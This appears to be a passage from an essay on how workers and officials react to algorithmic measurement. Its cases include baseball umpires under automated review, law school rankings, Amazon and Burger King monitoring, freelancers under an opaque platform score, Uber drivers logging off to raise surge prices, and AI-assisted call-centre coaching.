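In 2026, Major League Baseball adopted a similar challenge system for umpires' calls on whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, the area where a batter should be able to hit it. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 4.1 million of these calls since 2015 and 8,447 challenges from the 2026 season. Of the challenges, 53.6% succeeded.

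In 2026 the edge of the strike zone that umpires enforced moved toward the automated zone by more than earlier trends would predict. How consistently they applied that edge largely followed its existing trend, so umpires seem to have changed where they set the edge more than how well they could see the ball. After one of their calls was reversed, they adjusted their calls near the corrected edge, but the adjustment did not reliably last into the next game.

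The automated strike zone differs slightly from the one in the traditional rulebook, which is a three-dimensional space above home plate that depends on the batter's stance. The automated zone is a flat rectangle over the middle of the plate, from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height (about 49 to 96 cm above the ground for a batter 1.80 m tall). An umpire who learns to match it becomes more accurate by the machine's standard but may depart from the traditional one. The new definition arrived together with the challenges, so it is hard to know how much each affected the umpires' calls.

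Earlier research had found that umpires favoured high-status players. Automated review reduced this favouritism in 2026, in addition to changing where umpires drew the edge of the strike zone. However, umpires still called the same pitch differently depending on the count of balls and strikes.

### Reactivity, or effort that follows the measure

Sociologists call it reactivity when people change their thinking and behaviour because someone is evaluating them. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder developed the idea in a 2007 article on American law schools and the US News & World Report rankings. ScienceGuide's *Hoe werken internationale rankings nu echt?*, a Dutch commentary on the article, names commensuration and the self-fulfilling prophecy as the two mechanisms they identified.

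Commensuration means turning different qualities into amounts of one thing. A school that trains good local lawyers and a school that produces influential scholarship become 40th and 45th on the same list, which hides the difference between their aims. A self-fulfilling prophecy is a judgement that becomes true because people act on it. If two equally good schools rank 40th and 50th by accident, strong applicants choose the higher one, and its next class has better test scores. If the ranking counts test scores, the accidental gap becomes real. A ranker's performative predictions can come true in the same way.

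Schools also compete for places in the rankings, since one can rise only if another falls. *Rating the Rankings* (Contexts, 2009) describes how this encourages schools to spend heavily on improving their numbers, whether or not the spending has any educational merit. They can do so because they know roughly which numbers count.

Monitoring at work can produce the same kind of shift. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* describes a 2020 study in which lorry drivers under electronic monitoring were less likely to exceed the legal limit on daily driving hours but more likely to crash. They may have crashed more because they hurried to finish the same journeys within the limit. The policy would have looked successful to a regulator who checked only recorded hours.

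The same article describes Patty, an AI chatbot that Burger King announced in 2026. It runs in employees' headsets and tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you". Those words are easy to count, but cashiers can say them while being unhelpful or forget them while being kind. If managers reward the count, they will probably hear the words more often, but service may not improve.

Pace is also easy to measure. According to *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon's warehouses, such workplaces set a required speed and check it against data from each worker's handheld device. In 2023, three current or former delivery drivers in Colorado sued Amazon, claiming that delivery quotas made it hard to take necessary breaks. Amazon sought arbitration and pointed out that the drivers work for outside contractors, and the case is still open. If the drivers are right, they met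 the quota partly by giving up breaks, which nobody was recording.

In all of these cases, people knew what the measure was, they could affect their results on it fairly directly, and it left out something that mattered. Freelancers whose platform keeps its formula secret don't know what the measure is, and they respond differently.

### Freelancers and a secret formula

For *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Rahman spent more than three years studying a large online platform for freelance work such as software engineering and design, interviewing people, collecting documents and registering as a user. At first the platform's ratings were easy to understand, but nearly every freelancer had close to five stars, so the ratings didn't help clients choose. The platform then introduced a score with an undisclosed formula, which made high scores rarer and harder to game.

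Freelancers often could not tell why their scores rose, fell or stayed the same after a project. In Rahman's own summary, *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (Marxist Sociology, 2021), one highly rated worker compares it to getting a grade in a class without knowing the criteria. The most successful workers understood the formula no better than others, much as experience had not made YouTube's ranker clearer to some creators. The platform offered no way to appeal.

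Some workers experimented, for instance by taking on different types of projects or contracts of different lengths. Others became cautious, and Rahman found that they protected their scores by refusing new clients or doing less work through the platform. Both responses occurred among workers with high and low scores.

How a freelancer responded depended on how much she relied on the platform for income and whether her score had already fallen. According to *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*, a summary of the research, highly rated freelancers who relied on the platform tended to experiment if their scores had fallen and to protect them if not.

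To see why this makes sense, suppose clients consider only freelancers who score 90 or above, and an unfamiliar type of project could raise or lower a score by five points. A freelancer with a score of 92 would gain no visibility from a success but could drop out of clients' searches after a failure. One who has fallen to 88 is already out of those searches, so a success would bring her back and a failure would change little.

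The two factors do not explain every response. Rahman also describes workers who relied on the platform and had lost points, yet risked suspension by trying to take clients off it. Workers who did not need the platform looked for work elsewhere, but no rival offered comparable access to clients. Both responses cost the platform money, because it earned nothing from work done outside the platform.

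Caution can also mean giving up income. Kellogg Insight reports that some freelancers cancelled a job when they expected a poor rating, even though this meant they weren't paid. In a study described by the Journal of Management Studies, freelancers said they had accepted lower payments in return for good reviews. Such discounts may raise a freelancer's score without any change in the work. An opaque formula can prevent some kinds of gaming, but freelancers can still bargain with clients over the ratings that go into it.

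### Drivers who act together

Ride-hailing drivers, unlike competing law schools or competing freelancers, sometimes have a reason to cooperate. Uber's software raises fares when there are many requests and few drivers, a system Uber calls surge pricing. Mareike Möhlmann, Lior Zalmanson and Ola Henfridsson interviewed drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts from an online drivers' forum, according to Sophos News (2017). They found drivers organising to log off at the same time so that the shortage would raise fares.

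Drivers also receive more when passengers pay more, according to a University of Warwick article about the research. The drivers' behaviour resembles gaming by creators because it changes what the software measures without changing how many people want to drive. But the drivers are trying to influence a price, not improve their individual scores.

Interviews and forum posts are good evidence that drivers discussed and organised logging off together to raise fares, but weak evidence of how often enough drivers took part to change the price. Anyone who stays logged on while others leave can collect the higher fares without giving up any work, so each driver has a reason to let the rest do it. Creators have less to gain from cooperating this way. If a hundred of them stopped posting for a day, the ranker would show viewers other people's posts.

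The researchers connect the drivers' behaviour to how Uber manages them. Drivers choose their own hours, which many value, but the app tracks them from the moment they log on. Möhlmann's Warwick Business School article *Algorithmic management learning from Uber's woes* concludes that this style of management may cut costs but also causes resentment and subversive behaviour that could harm the company. PBS's *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing* (2017) quotes the researchers describing these responses as ways to "regain their autonomy". On that account, the drivers wanted some control over their work as well as higher fares.

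### When monitoring improves the work

Employers have good reasons to want automated records, since a manager can listen to only a few calls and those may be unrepresentative. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied a large European financial company where trainers had reviewed three calls per agent before each coaching session. Its 147 agents handled 187,839 calls in 11 months, or roughly 116 a month each. If an agent mishandles 5% of her calls, three calls picked at random have a 14% chance of including at least one of these, while a month's full record would include about six.

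In 2023 the company gave the trainers of two of its five teams an AI analysis of every call. The software labelled the topics, hold time and features of the agent's speech, such as filler words. Trainers decided what to discuss with each agent, and agents never had direct access to the data.

Calls in the two teams became about 60 seconds (roughly 9%) shorter. Newer agents shortened their calls by 17%, put customers on hold for less time and got better at topics they had found difficult. Experienced agents shortened theirs by 7%, mainly by speaking more concisely. Customer satisfaction rose slightly, though the increase was only marginally significant. It should have fallen if agents had just been rushing customers.

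The software also analysed the calls of agents in the other teams throughout the period, so the comparison measures the benefit of coaching people with better information and provides little evidence about what happens when a company starts monitoring them. It covers only two treated teams at one company, but it is the best evidence here that automated oversight can lead to improvement instead of gaming. The trainers were former agents who already met their teams regularly and could ignore a figure that made no sense in context.

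Monitoring without that kind of support has a weaker record. Daniel Ravid, a management researcher at the University of New Mexico, combined studies covering more than 23,000 people in 2022 and found no correlation between the level of monitoring and performance, though he did find more stress, Scientific American reports. A 2025 review by the psychologist Cornelius König also found little evidence that monitoring improves performance. König thinks workers may try harder for a while and then get used to being watched, much like the short-lived adjustments of baseball umpires.

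An average near zero can include gains in some workplaces and losses in others. In *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, Kala and Lyons (2025) used an online labour market to test one possible reason for this difference. They randomly chose whether to monitor workers and whether to explain that choice by referring to the workers' earlier output. Monitoring had no significant effect on average, but using it or removing it without this explanation reduced output.

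Scientific American describes what appears to be the same experiment. The best workers' output fell by nearly 20% when they could switch off the monitoring but weren't told why they had that option. It did not fall when they learned that they had earned the option through good work. If monitoring alone had kept them working, the explanation should not have mattered.

Employers' strongest case for automated oversight may be safety. An Australian mining company used headbands that track brainwaves to detect fatigue, and fatigue-related accidents fell almost to zero, according to the same article. A tired miner cannot easily fake alertness and benefits from the warning. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* also cites research in which women doing gig work felt safer because of automated tracking. These measures are close to what workers and employers both want, so workers have less room to shift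 their effort away from it.

### Whether workers trust the monitoring

People may dislike automated monitoring even when its purpose is to protect them. In *Let Me Check on You*, Nikolova (2026) asked 2,172 Dutch adults to rate otherwise identical jobs in which human supervisors, AI or both checked safety. People expected work to be less satisfying and less meaningful when AI was involved, and thought AI monitoring showed less respect for workers' privacy and dignity. Adding a human supervisor to the AI did not reduce the effect on satisfaction or meaning, so employers can't assume that promising human involvement will reassure staff.

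Nikolova's participants were imagining these jobs, and people may react more strongly to the idea of an AI manager than to a real one. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) makes this point about many earlier studies, which only pretended that an AI was evaluating people. Its own experiment used a working AI manager in the video game Minecraft, and workers tolerated lower pay without losing motivation. That does not mean they trusted the manager.

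Trust also depends on what employers do with the records. In a survey experiment in *Labor as Capital*, workers who learned that employers might use surveillance data to train AI models said they were less willing to document their work and more likely to avoid monitoring. A company that collects data both to coach its staff and to automate their jobs could therefore end up with worse data for both. Explaining the monitoring helps with trust as well as output. Ravid's analysis found that workers who understood how their employer monitored them and used the data felt more fairly treated and more satisfied with their jobs.

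### How an employee's position differs from a creator's

An employee whose figures are poor may lose her job, so she has more reason than a creator to be cautious about experimenting. Rahman's high-scoring freelancers, who relied on the platform, likewise avoided anything that might lower their ratings. Because the employee tries fewer things, she will also learn less about what the software rewards.

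Leaving is also harder for employees than for creators. A creator can publish the same video on several platforms and see where it does best, but most employees have one employer at a time and need another job before they can quit. The freelancers Rahman studied could leave their platform in principle, but many stayed because no other platform was comparable. An employer may therefore see few resignations even when staff strongly object to the monitoring, and the damage may instead appear as less effort or poorer records.

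Employees have an advantage over creators because a supervisor can overrule the software, for instance by accepting that a call took 20 minutes because the customer had just lost her husband. Creators rarely have anyone like that to ask. Freelancers are in between, because they do paid work for clients but, as Rahman told Kellogg Insight, have no manager to talk to about a bad customer. The umpires are in the reverse position to employees, because they make the first decision and the machine can overrule them.

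Workers also have to consider what a supervisor will think of the data. In Almog's *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), 450 Upwork freelancers sorted images with the help of AI recommendations. The firm would invite 30% of them back at double pay, guided by a personnel specialist's feedback. Workers followed the AI less and performed worse when the specialist could see how often they had changed their answers to match it than when the specialist could see only their accuracy. They were probably worried about looking dependent on the AI. Employers who want people to use a helpful tool may get better work by recording the results but keeping use of the tool private.
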